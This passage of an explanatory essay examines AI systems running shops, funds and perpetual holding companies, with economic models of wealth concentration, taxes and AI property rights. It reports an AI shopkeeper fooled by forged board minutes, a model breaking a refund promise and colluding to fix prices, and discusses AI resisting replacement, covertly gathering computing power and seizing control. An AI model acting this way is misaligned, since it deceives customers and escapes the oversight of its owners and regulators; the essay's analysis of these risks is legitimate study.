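Brensing leaves open how well AI-run companies would perform, and so far the evidence comes mostly from small shops, simulations and short trading contests. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the products, set prices and emailed suppliers, and people stocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money.

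Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested a version in their own newsroom. They talked it into giving away much of its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. One reporter gave it forged board minutes suspending the powers of the AI system acting as chief executive, and the system accepted them. This weakness would be disastrous in a holding company, because anyone with a convincing forgery could take control. But a system trained to distrust such documents might refuse a real order from its owners.

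Simulations can cover longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), AI models ran a vending machine business over many simulated days. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for a human who tried the task once. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often after it misunderstood a delivery date or forgot an order. One model stopped trading and tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

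Occasional failures matter much more over decades than in a short test. If an AI system had a 1 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that destroyed the whole fortune, the fortune would have a 74 per cent chance of surviving 30 years and a 40 per cent chance of surviving 90.

Andon Labs later built a harder version of the test that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. The model was sometimes dishonest. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and in a version with several competing machines it got its rivals to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money, so the test does not show how it would behave under ordinary instructions. Models released since then may do considerably better.

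The results from investing are mixed. In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest, *Alpha Arena*, in which six AI models were each given $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. After about two and a half weeks, two models had made money, the better one gaining 22 per cent, and the other four had lost between 31 and 63 per cent. All six together had lost about 28 per cent. Because the contest was so short and involved large bets on volatile assets, it is very weak evidence of how any of the models would manage a portfolio of shares.

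Studies based on past prices cover much longer periods. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested trading strategies based on language models on about 20 years of data and more than 100 stocks. The gains that earlier studies had reported from shorter periods and fewer stocks largely disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. By contrast, in *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, deHaan, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a simpler kind of machine learning to adjust the portfolios of American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020, and the adjusted portfolios beat 93 per cent of the human managers. But the trades were simulated, so they could not move prices, and much of the advantage would vanish if many investors used the same method. A real fund that uses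 AI to pick shares, the Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF, trailed the S&P 500 by a wide margin in the seven years after it opened in 2017.

A fortune can last without beating the market. An index fund already reinvests by rule when companies die, and a fairly simple program could keep buying shares in one for decades. The harder tasks are resisting fraud, dealing with courts and tax authorities, choosing directors, and keeping to the same aim when circumstances change. None of these trials tested all of those tasks for even a few years.

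No current model is likely to stay in service for decades. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, less than a year after it had run a shop. A holding structure that replaced its model every year would use about 30 models in 30 years, and each new one might interpret the founder's instructions differently. Whoever chose the next model could in effect dismiss the old one, even in a company with no human owner.

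## What AI management would change in the growth of a fortune

An AI manager that only matched the market could still make a fortune grow faster than most families' fortunes do. Most of the improvement would come from keeping money in the portfolio.

### The drains an AI manager could remove

In the earlier example, a family's fortune earned 7 per cent a year after inflation but grew by only 3 per cent, as fast as total wealth, so the family's share stayed the same and each heir's share fell.

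| Drain | Yearly cost in the example | What an AI manager could do |
|---|---|---|
| Division among heirs | 2.3% for each heir | Keep the fortune in one structure |
| Spending | 2% | Pay nothing out |
| Gifts | 0.5% | Give nothing away |
| Taxes | 1.5% | Delay some of them |
| Succession and inattention | Part of any shortfall in the return | Reinvest promptly and keep the same policy after the founder dies |
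| New firms with human founders | Part of the growth of total wealth | Very little, while founders keep much of what they create |

A lawyer could stop a fortune from being divided, spent or given away without any AI, by writing a trust that forbids payouts. The largest Wallenberg foundation has human managers and pays out only 0.8 per cent of its assets a year. But human trustees can raise their own pay, as the Bishop Estate's did, or give in to relatives who want money, and somebody has to replace them when they retire. An AI manager has no relatives, but nobody knows whether it would still refuse payouts after its underlying model had been changed dozens of times.

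Suppose the structure never divides, spends or gives, and pays 0.25 per cent a year for computing, audits and legal advice. The yearly growth of its share of total wealth is then

7 − 1.5 − 0.25 − 3 = 2.25 per cent

With continuous compounding, the share doubles in about 31 years and is about 9.5 times as large after a century. Over that century, a fortune of $100 million grows to about $19 billion in dollars of the founder's time. The original family would have about $2 billion, shared among roughly ten heirs.

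This assumes that the manager never makes a fatal mistake. If each structure had a 1 per cent risk of ruin each year, most would have nothing after a century, although the average share, counting the failures as zero, would be about 3.5 times the original.

The calculation also assumes that few other owners do the same. If AI-run structures that reinvest everything already held a substantial part of all wealth, and everyone else's wealth kept growing by 3 per cent a year, the structures' growth would speed up the growth of total wealth. Their share would therefore rise more slowly.

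| Structures' share of all wealth at the start | Yearly growth of that share at first | Share after a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 100% | None | 100% |

If every large holder adopted the policy, none would gain on the others, but together they would still gain on people who kept spending, until the large holders owned nearly everything. These figures are probably too high for today's economy, because they are based on a constant 7 per cent return even though owners would save far more than before, which would normally push returns down.

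### Trammell and Patel's argument

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think advanced AI could remove this limit. Their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, starts from Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate until wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and each worker's time becomes more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this view for the American economy.

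Full automation would end that correction. Here it means that machines are abundant and can make everything people value, or a close substitute. An extra robot then stays useful even if nobody is free to operate it. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners instead of workers, has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, but in this scenario it approaches 100 per cent.

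People's incomes would then depend almost entirely on what they owned. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, the gap would be enormous but would stop growing. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep growing, because rich people tend to save a larger fraction and earn higher returns.

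Returns can rise with wealth because the same investment research earns more on a larger fortune. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, imagine that researching investments full time adds 5 percentage points to a person's yearly return. That is worth $50 million a year to someone with $1 billion, but only $500 to someone with $10,000, who would do better to get a job. The paper also cites Scandinavian studies that disagree about how much of the actual gap in returns comes from better information. Richer Norwegians earned more even within the same type of asset, whereas richer Swedes earned more mostly by taking more risk.

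Companies without publicly traded shares may widen the gap. According to Trammell and Patel, these companies now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and small investors can rarely buy into them.

Human founders have limited old fortunes by creating new firms and keeping much of the gain. Trammell and Patel expect this source of turnover to disappear when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that owners can buy and pass on. But new firms could still displace some existing owners, because an AI entrepreneur would enrich whoever owned it. An old fortune with no stake in that system would fall behind in relative wealth, just as it does when a human founder succeeds.

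The remaining danger to a fortune is an heir who spends it. Without wages, the family could never earn the money back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect owners to invest more in ways to bind themselves and their heirs, such as strict trusts. They add that AI systems may be easier to commit to a policy than people are. Foundations that spend slowly would also gain, because a 5 per cent payout rule hardly matters when capital earns several times as much.

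### The Kelly rule

Owners who saved equally would still end up with very different fortunes if they took different risks. Under the Kelly rule, an investor chooses the investments that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Returns multiply over time and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so the rule gives the fastest typical growth over a long series of investments.

Take a bet that wins 60 per cent of the time, and pays a profit equal to the stake. An owner who bets a fraction f of her current wealth each time has an expected growth rate, per bet, of

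0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.2, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The table shows what happens to $1 over 100 bets. The typical result is for exactly 60 wins.

| Fraction of wealth bet each time | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 40% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | Nothing | $83 million |

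Larger bets raise the average because a few very lucky owners win enormous sums, but they ruin the typical owner. Smaller bets are safer, but owners who make them fall behind. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves the same fraction and has the same investments available, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time.

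This doesn't make the rule right for everyone, since an owner may reasonably prefer slower growth with less risk. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who start far behind should instead take unusually large risks. Such people would probably go bust, but they would have no other hope of catching up.

An AI manager could keep following the Kelly rule through a market crash that might frighten a person into selling, but it would still need to estimate the odds correctly. If it put the chance of winning an even-money bet at 60 per cent, the rule would have it stake 20 per cent of the fortune each time. If the true chance were 55 per cent, the fortune would not grow in the long run. Nobody knows the exact odds on shares, so a manager with too much confidence in its forecasts could destroy a fortune while following the formula.

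### What needs full automation

The reworked example describes an ordinary economy, with wages, human founders and a 7 per cent return, in which one owner pays nothing out. It does not assume robots that can replace workers. The economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient families would eventually own all the capital, and Robert Becker proved this in 1980 for a simple model in which people still work for wages.

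*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) models automation in a way that helps separate its effects from those of lasting ownership. People in the model die at random and consume their remaining wealth when they do, leaving nothing to their children, which keeps fortunes from growing for ever. Among people with the same wage, the concentration of income depends only on the net capital share, which is capital's share of income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

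The formula implies that the top 1 per cent of such a group receive about 4 per cent of its income if this share is 30 per cent, about 16 per cent if it is 60 per cent, and 63 per cent if it is 90 per cent. Automation can therefore concentrate income even if nobody inherits anything. But if families passed on all their wealth, the model would no longer settle on one distribution of wealth, and initial inequality could persist. An owner that never died would have the same effect at any level of automation.

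Much of Trammell and Patel's argument requires full or nearly full automation. Otherwise human founders keep creating fortunes, and workers can save from their wages. A few AI-run structures could still increase their share of total wealth for a century, but if most owners began to save everything, returns would fall and wages would rise.

### Would labour's share fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks that Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that easy automation would lead to workers receiving almost nothing. For that to happen, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital keeps growing only while an additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward somebody for saving.

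Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and that savers might want a 3 per cent return on top of that. For accumulation to continue indefinitely, the next machine would have to earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already existed. If it earned less, accumulation would stop, perhaps with the capital share at 70 or 80 per cent.

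This requirement may be less demanding than it looks, because the progress that makes last year's machine obsolete also lets a dollar buy a more productive one. Albrecht recognises both effects and leaves open which would be stronger. Still, he is right that a rising capital share need not reach 100 per cent. That matters a great deal to workers, because a fifth of the income of a very rich economy could still pay high wages.

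His objection applies less to a single, very patient owner. When accumulation stops in his model, capital still earns 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation, and ordinary savers consume that income. An owner who consumed nothing would increase her share of capital until she owned so much that her saving reduced returns.

### Competition and returns

In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell argued that some people would never have enough. Someone who wanted to explore the universe would keep saving after others had stopped, and over time people like her would own most of the wealth. Patel suggested that AI systems that preferred to accumulate resources would similarly become more common. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, answered that much depends on the return to capital. If people had nearly everything they wanted from machines, another data centre would earn little,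 so rich owners would have less reason to invest and would consume more.

Competition between AI managers would also reduce the rewards for skill. Trammell and Patel expect that people with the same budget for investment advice will eventually get equally good advice. This would not affect the reworked example, which does not assume that the manager beats the market.

A general fall in share returns would matter more. If the structure earned 4.75 per cent instead of 7, with the same costs and total wealth still growing by 3 per cent, its share of that wealth would stop rising. This could happen if, for instance, new firms or workers' savings provided more of the growth in wealth. So the 2.25 per cent gain depends at least as much on today's high share returns as on the quality of the AI system.

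### Would property rights survive?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds the assumptions implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will remain the main owners of capital and can still make sensible decisions about it. Their remedies also need a government that can collect taxes. Above all, Mowshowitz doubts that private property would survive on an unlimited scale once AI systems could do everything better than people. If AI systems could own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to systems instructed to pursue them.

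History gives some support to his doubts about property. Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, and the occupation authorities in Japan took the zaibatsu families' shares, even though the owners had held them lawfully. The arrival of AI systems far more capable than people could change who holds power even more than those events did.

But the objection is strongest against the distant future that Trammell and Patel describe, in which the descendants of today's investors might own galaxies. The AI-run structure needs courts and share registers to keep working for only about 31 years to double its share, and many foundations have lasted much longer than that. Mowshowitz's prediction about AI ownership also fits the example quite well, since a structure that never spends could keep accumulating wealth for its AI manager's aims even while humans still legally owned it.

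### Taxes on large owners

A yearly wealth tax of 2.25 per cent would cancel the structure's gain:

7 − 1.5 − 0.25 − 2.25 − 3 = 0

Together with the structure's existing taxes, this tax would take just over half of its return after inflation. To work this way, the tax has to fall mainly on large owners. If everyone paid 2.25 per cent of their wealth, total wealth would probably grow more slowly too, and the structure could keep much of its advantage. But a tax that starts only above a certain level of wealth gives an AI manager a reason to split the fortune among many companies, each below the limit. Tax officials would then need to know that the companies belonged to the same fortune.

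The table shows the level at which each measure would keep the structure's share of wealth constant if total wealth still grew by 3 per cent a year.

| Measure | Level needed | Problem with an AI-run structure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wealth tax | 2.25% | It may move assets abroad or split them up |
| Tax every 10 years | 20% | The same, with more time to prepare |
| Inheritance tax every 30 years | 49% | It may have no heirs and no deaths |
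| Minimum yearly spending | 2.25% | It may count investments as spending |
| Tax on consumption | No rate is enough | It may consume almost nothing |

Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances. People care less about money they leave behind than money they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than a tax on living owners. Mowshowitz replies that very rich people, or AI systems, may not die in such a future. Perpetual trusts already create a similar difficulty. Britain deals with it by charging many trusts up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years. That is up to about 0.6 per cent a year, just over a quarter of what the example requires.

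Workers may bear part of a tax on capital. As Albrecht explains, savers who want 4 per cent after tax will need 8 per cent before tax if the state takes half of their investment income. They will stop paying for machines that earn less, so workers will have less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax would prevent owners from escaping to another country, but they could still save less.

This objection no longer applies if machines have already replaced workers, as Mowshowitz points out, because there are then no wages to protect. It is also weaker for a structure instructed to reinvest everything, because such a structure would not start consuming if the tax lowered its return. The tax would still leave less money for new machines, unless the government invested the revenue itself.

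Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all the capital and uses some of its output for purposes that do not benefit people. Taxes on wages and human consumption would miss most of this economy. They compare the entity's capital to a growing tree, which will yield less later if people harvest too much now. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. If the capital can grow by 20 per cent a year and people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best tax rises to about 11 per cent.

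In the reworked example, a 4 per cent tax would reduce the structure's share by 1.75 per cent a year, halving it in about 40 years. But Korinek and Lockwood chose their rates to provide people with income, not to limit an owner's power. In their fast-growing case, the entity's capital still grows by almost 7 per cent a year after the 11 per cent tax.

### Spending rules and wider access

A minimum spending rule would extend the payout rule for foundations to private owners. In the example, a 5 per cent requirement would reduce the structure's share by 2.75 per cent a year. But if automation raised returns to 20 per cent, the same rule might barely slow the structure's growth. Trammell and Patel describe such a rule as, in effect, a 100 per cent tax on saving beyond a certain point.

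The law would also have to define spending. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that owners might meet the requirement with something close to investment, such as research. An AI-run structure might count buying itself better computers as spending. Mowshowitz worries instead that owners would waste huge amounts of resources to comply.

Trammell and Patel also suggest helping ordinary investors earn the returns that rich people get. Governments could make it easier for fast-growing private firms to list their shares, or let banks invest savers' deposits more widely. This would also reduce displacement, since more people would own new firms before they became large.

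Wider access could increase long-run inequality, though, because narrowing the gap in returns does so in Best and Dogra's model. Suppose someone could earn $50,000 a year from a job. If managing her money full time adds 5 percentage points to her return, she needs $1 million to make it worthwhile. If it adds only half a point, she needs $10 million. Fewer people then manage capital, and each of them owns more of it. Best and Dogra consider it more efficient for a few people to manage capital for everyone and share the income, much as Alaska's oil fund pays a dividend to residents.

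The result depends on the cost of people's time, so cheap AI managers might weaken it. A small saver could then get good advice without giving up her job, but she might still be unable to invest in a private company that accepts only large investors.

*Universal basic capital* would go further by giving everyone a share of the capital itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that it could produce the same after-tax incomes as a capital tax that funded a universal income. The paper speculates that the tax would give owners more reason to evade it or lobby for smaller payments. Imas pointed out in Patel's interview that somebody would still have to choose which assets people received. A public portfolio built around today's leading AI company could become worthless if an unknown robotics company took over its market.

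### Capital that moves abroad

Owners can also avoid a tax by investing in another country. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make this easier, even if nobody ships machines across a border, since owners can build new machines abroad instead of at home. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all her returns in the one with the lower tax. She would have twice as much capital there as in the other country after around a decade if the return were 5 per cent a year, and after at most a year if it were 100 per cent. Automated factories also would not need skilled local workers, and some might operate in international waters or in space.

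Large countries can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small economies. A 2010 American law threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that did not report their American customers. Trammell and Patel credit it with making Switzerland give up its banking secrecy. In an automated economy, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

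Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could still enforce a tax on Earth by restricting capital movements and pressuring weaker countries. He is less sure that they would want to once ordinary voters had no economic or military importance. He also expects a wealth tax in a single American state to drive rich owners away, and strongly opposes the one proposed in California.

An AI-run holding structure might be able to leave a country more easily than a billionaire could, because it has no home or friends to give up. It could move its legal registration and still own the same companies. Countries could still tax the profits those companies made within their borders, or the dividends they paid to foreign owners. But if the structure kept half of its assets outside the 2.25 per cent wealth tax, its share of total wealth would still grow by about 1.1 per cent a year and double in about 62 years.

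## Whether lasting AI-run owners are more dangerous than lasting AI-run firms

The ability to move abroad is one reason to fear an AI-run holding structure more than a single AI-run company. A hypothetical comparison shows several others, and some reasons to fear the company more.

Two AI systems each run $10 billion of assets with no debts. The first runs a firm that makes delivery robots and never dies. The second runs a holding company that owns 50 companies worth $200 million each, one of which makes delivery robots. Three or four of the 50 (about 7 per cent) fail each year, and the AI system buys replacements. People own the shares of both the firm and the holding company, and human directors sign what the AI systems decide. The holding company's AI system chooses the investments, decides how to vote its shares and picks the subsidiaries' directors, but each subsidiary has its own managers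 and staff.

### A lawsuit and a failed product

Suppose faulty robots injure people, and a court orders the maker to pay $1.5 billion.

| Who made the robots | Injured people receive | Wealth left |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| A subsidiary | $200 million | $9.8 billion |
| A subsidiary, and the court makes the parent pay too | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |

In the second case, the victims go without $1.3 billion because of limited liability, as the hotel company's creditors did. They could ask the court to pierce the corporate veil and hold the parent liable, but they would struggle to prove abuse by a parent that had bought 50 genuine businesses. Brensing cites a proposal by Hadfield and Koh that AI agents should have their own assets, which courts could seize. The robot subsidiary already has such assets, but far too few, so the rule would also have to set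 a minimum.

The trial would also reveal less about the holding structure than about the firm. The injured people's lawyers can usually demand relevant internal records from the defendant. The firm's records could cover anything its AI system did, but the subsidiary's records would cover only one of the 50 companies, unless the court makes the parent hand over its records too.

Suppose the robots are safe but nobody wants the new model. The firm has spent $3 billion developing it and may have to borrow, which lets lenders set conditions, such as human approval of large projects. The holding company loses at most the $200 million in its robot company. If the other 49 companies earn 7 per cent a year, they bring in $686 million, so the AI system can buy a replacement company without asking anyone for money.

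On the other hand, each failure lets people see inside the holding structure. When a company goes into liquidation, an outside official usually takes over its property and records. At 7 per cent a year this would happen about 35 times in a decade, and the records should include the parent's instructions to each dead company. Someone who collected these records could learn a good deal about how the AI system behaves, whereas a firm that never dies would never have to hand over its records in liquidation.

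### A regulator's order and a change of aims

If a transport regulator bans the robots from one country's streets, an AI-run firm that makes them loses a market and cannot quickly use its factories for something else. Inspectors know where those factories are and can check that the firm obeys. An AI-run holding company can close its robot company and put the money it recovers into delivery drones, which the ban does not cover, or into robots in another country. The ban gets the robots off the streets in both cases. But if the problem was that the AI system habitually cut corners on safety, the holding company's system will go on doing so in a business that the regulator does not supervise.

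A court order against the holding company would have much more effect. Its wealth consists of entries in share registers and bank accounts. If a court froze them, the AI system could no longer trade or vote shares in any of the 50 companies, but the companies could go on paying their staff and serving customers. A judge might hesitate to freeze the AI-run firm's accounts, because that would stop its wages and deliveries. The holding company's assets would be harder to freeze if it held its shares through several countries, because courts in all of them would have to cooperate.

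Next, suppose each AI system slowly begins to favour expanding its own computing power over making profits. In the firm, the computing bill would rise as spending on robots fell, and the engineers would probably notice. The holding company's AI system could buy a chip designer, a power company and a data centre, each at a fair price and each profitable. Nobody working at any of them would see anything strange, so a person would have to look at the whole portfolio and ask why it contained those three businesses. Once somebody noticed, though, the purchases would be fairly easy to reverse, because the holding company could sell the businesses to other investors, whereas the firm would have to rebuild its robot research.

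### Replacing the AI system

The owners now want a different AI system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain why the old one might resist. They argue that a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one that shares 80 per cent. The owner therefore has a strong incentive to switch, and the old system has a strong incentive to prevent the switch because it cannot achieve its goals once it is shut down.

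In the firm, the old system controls the machines and has much of the know-how. A new one would have to learn to run the factories, and the owners might put up with a bad system for years to avoid stopping production. The holding company's AI system is easier to replace because it mostly gives instructions and handles paperwork. Its directors can tell the banks and registries that it no longer has any authority, and the subsidiaries' managers can keep the companies going while a person or another system takes over. This advantage disappears if the same AI system also runs the subsidiaries' factories, or if their managers owe it their jobs and side with it.

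### Where the danger is greater

The comparison favors the firm by assuming that it never dies. A real firm with the same yearly risk of dying as the subsidiaries would probably not last 30 years.

The holding company could also control more than a robot firm of equal wealth. If it bought 51 per cent of each company instead of all of it, its $10 billion would control companies worth almost $20 billion. Its AI system could then follow one plan across many industries. For example, a power company could give a data centre cheap electricity while a newspaper in the same group campaigned against politicians who wanted to regulate both. Index-fund savers also own parts of all these businesses, but they have no such plan. The robot firm could try something similar, but it would first have to buy companies in each industry, which would make it a holding company too.

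But the holding company's power depends entirely on people accepting its legal claims. The power company's managers cut their prices because the holding company can dismiss them. If a court took away its shares, the managers could ignore its AI system, which would have no other power over them. The firm's AI system, by contrast, might still control robots and factories after a court had ruled against it.

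Which is more dangerous depends mainly on whether courts, registries and banks still work. If they do, the holding structure seems more dangerous. It survives failures that would ruin a firm and leaves more victims unpaid. A court also needs a legal reason to freeze its assets, and a patient owner that obeys the law may never provide one. If the AI system can defy the courts, the firm is more dangerous because it already has the machines. A holding structure whose AI system also ran the subsidiaries' factories would combine both dangers.

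### Losing influence while keeping ownership

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI system obeyed the courts. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot neglect them completely. If AI systems do the work instead, the second reason disappears, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.

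In the milder version of this future, people become richer through shares or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities.

The milder version could come about even if the holding company's AI system did exactly what it was told. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, so suppose that 35 of the 50 subsidiaries sell to consumers. The owners have told the AI system to seek the best return. Businesses that serve other AI systems have become slightly more profitable, so it replaces every company that fails with one of these. After ten years about 17 of the 35 consumer businesses are left, and after 30 years about four. The short lives of companies, which Wei counted as a protection, speed up the change here. The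 robot firm would have to redesign its products to make the same shift.

The human shareholders could stop this at any annual meeting, but they would first have to notice it and then agree to accept a lower return while rival owners grew faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to defeat most attempts to hold back. Today's index funds give their view some support. The savers in them have almost no influence on what companies do, yet companies still have to serve those people as customers and attract them as workers. This suggests that companies have stayed useful to people because they need customers and workers, rather than because people own shares, although laws and taxes have also helped.

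If a government taxed AI-run owners to give everyone an income, it would come to depend on those owners for revenue, and its citizens would depend on it for their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' cooperation less and can become less responsive to them. The government would also have a reason to please the owners, and a holding company that could threaten to leave would have more influence over it than a firm with factories it could not move.

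*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption. In the example, if progress stalled while people still earned wages, consumer businesses would stay profitable and the AI system would have less reason to abandon them.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track human influence directly, for instance by measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. For a holding structure, these measures would have to include decisions at the parent company. All 50 subsidiaries have human managers, so a survey of only the operating companies would miss the AI's decisions at the parent.

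### Property rights as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make AI systems less dangerous by letting them own property, make contracts and sue when harmed. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that pursue long-term goals of their own and are at least as capable as people. Under present law, such a system would own nothing and could expect its maker to switch it off if its goals were wrong, so further threats would hardly deter it. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

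They show how contracts solve a much smaller dilemma, in which a buyer offers to pay 3 for goods worth 6 to the buyer and 1 to the seller.

| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a contract, each side gains by cheating, so rational traders do not make a deal. A contract lets the victim sue, which leaves a cheat with a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 she would have had by keeping her word.

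No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on very many ordinary contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Over many years, these trades could become worth more to each side than anything it could seize in a war. War also wastes resources. In their example, it would destroy 20 per cent of them and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave each more than 40 per cent.

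People own the shares and can dismiss either of the AI systems in the comparison, so neither system has anything to lose in this sense. A misaligned system in that position would have the incentives that worry Salib and Goldstein, and $10 billion to act on them. A company with no human owner would be closer to their proposal, but it would lack the duties they would attach to AI property.

If each AI system instead legally owned everything it ran, the one that owned the holding company would have more reason to keep the peace. The shares it held would be worthless without courts and registries, whereas the firm's robots would still work. Guive Assadi's case for AI property rights relies on this kind of interest. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he proposes letting AI systems earn wages and hold any property a human can, including stocks, land and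 bonds. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AI systems with property would want to preserve the legal system, and that owners avoid violent seizures for fear of being the next victims.

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends more on AI systems having a reason to hire people. An AI system might be better than people at everything and still pay them to maintain its servers, because its computing time was worth more on other work. It would have this reason only if human labour didn't use up whatever the AI system was short of. An AI system short of specialised chips could gain by employing people, who don't need those chips to live. But if it were short of energy, it might have a reason to let people starve, since they need energy too.

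Even a peaceful AI owner could come to own a great deal. In an online discussion of *ai rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that people might still do some work better or more cheaply. That could explain why people would still have jobs, but not why they would own much, since many workers today earn good wages and own almost no shares.

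Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AI systems rights could backfire if one used its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer feared war or gained from trade. They suggest forbidding AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. They also think that giving AI systems rights to privacy and to copy themselves would make people less safe. Penalties should depend on how much a violation helps the system gain power, since the violation may do no immediate harm.

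These duties would be easier to impose on the firm than on the holding company, which could buy a chip designer instead of improving itself directly. Suppose one subsidiary held an illegal stake in a weapons maker, and the stake was worth $500 million to the AI system. If the subsidiary had only $200 million, a fine could take no more than that, and the system would still profit. The duties and fines would have to cover the parent and everything it controlled.

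### The case against legal personhood

The Future of Life Institute and Harari oppose any legal personhood for AI systems. Brakel quotes Harari's fear that companies with no humans behind them could become the most successful in the world, lobbying politicians and suing people. Brakel doubts that the law could meaningfully punish an AI system. He says nobody knows whether taking its money has the same effect as fining a person, or whether threatening to switch it off works like threatening a person with prison.

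Salib and Goldstein would answer that only behaviour matters. An AI system that needs money for its goals has a reason to avoid fines, whether or not it feels anything. This seems right for a system with steady long-term aims, such as an owner trying to build up a fortune over a century. It is less convincing for a system whose aims drift or that behaves as erratically as some of the models that ran vending machines, because a fine deters a system only if it connects the loss with what it did and plans differently afterwards.

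Refusing legal personhood to AI systems would not change the comparison between AI-run owners and AI-run firms, because the holding company and the firm are already legal persons. Brakel also argues that the present rules keep people accountable, because the companies that create AI systems are responsible for them. Ordinary subsidiaries already weaken that protection, as in the robot example, where the victims are left $1.3 billion short.

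Changing course is also a problem. Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate. They admit that the rights could be hard to withdraw once AI systems were part of everyday economic life, but they think people would unite against AI systems after a frightening event, such as a failed attempt to take power. The holding company that gradually stops serving consumers would never cause an event like that, and its human owners would see good returns every year.

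### Would a misaligned AI need property law?

An AI system strong enough to take whatever it wanted would not need to legally own anything. *on owning galaxies* adds that a vastly superhuman system could get people to sign away their property legally. It also suggests that many AI systems might respect each other's property but not people's, because people would not be parties to the AI systems' agreements. This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument that owners protect each other out of fear. When Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, many English landowners bought it from the Crown instead of defending the monks in case they were next.

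At the other extreme, a very weak system could do little harm with or without property rights. Salib and Goldstein also note that a reasonably capable system without rights could still gain resources by persuading people to help it, making promises or copying itself across the internet.

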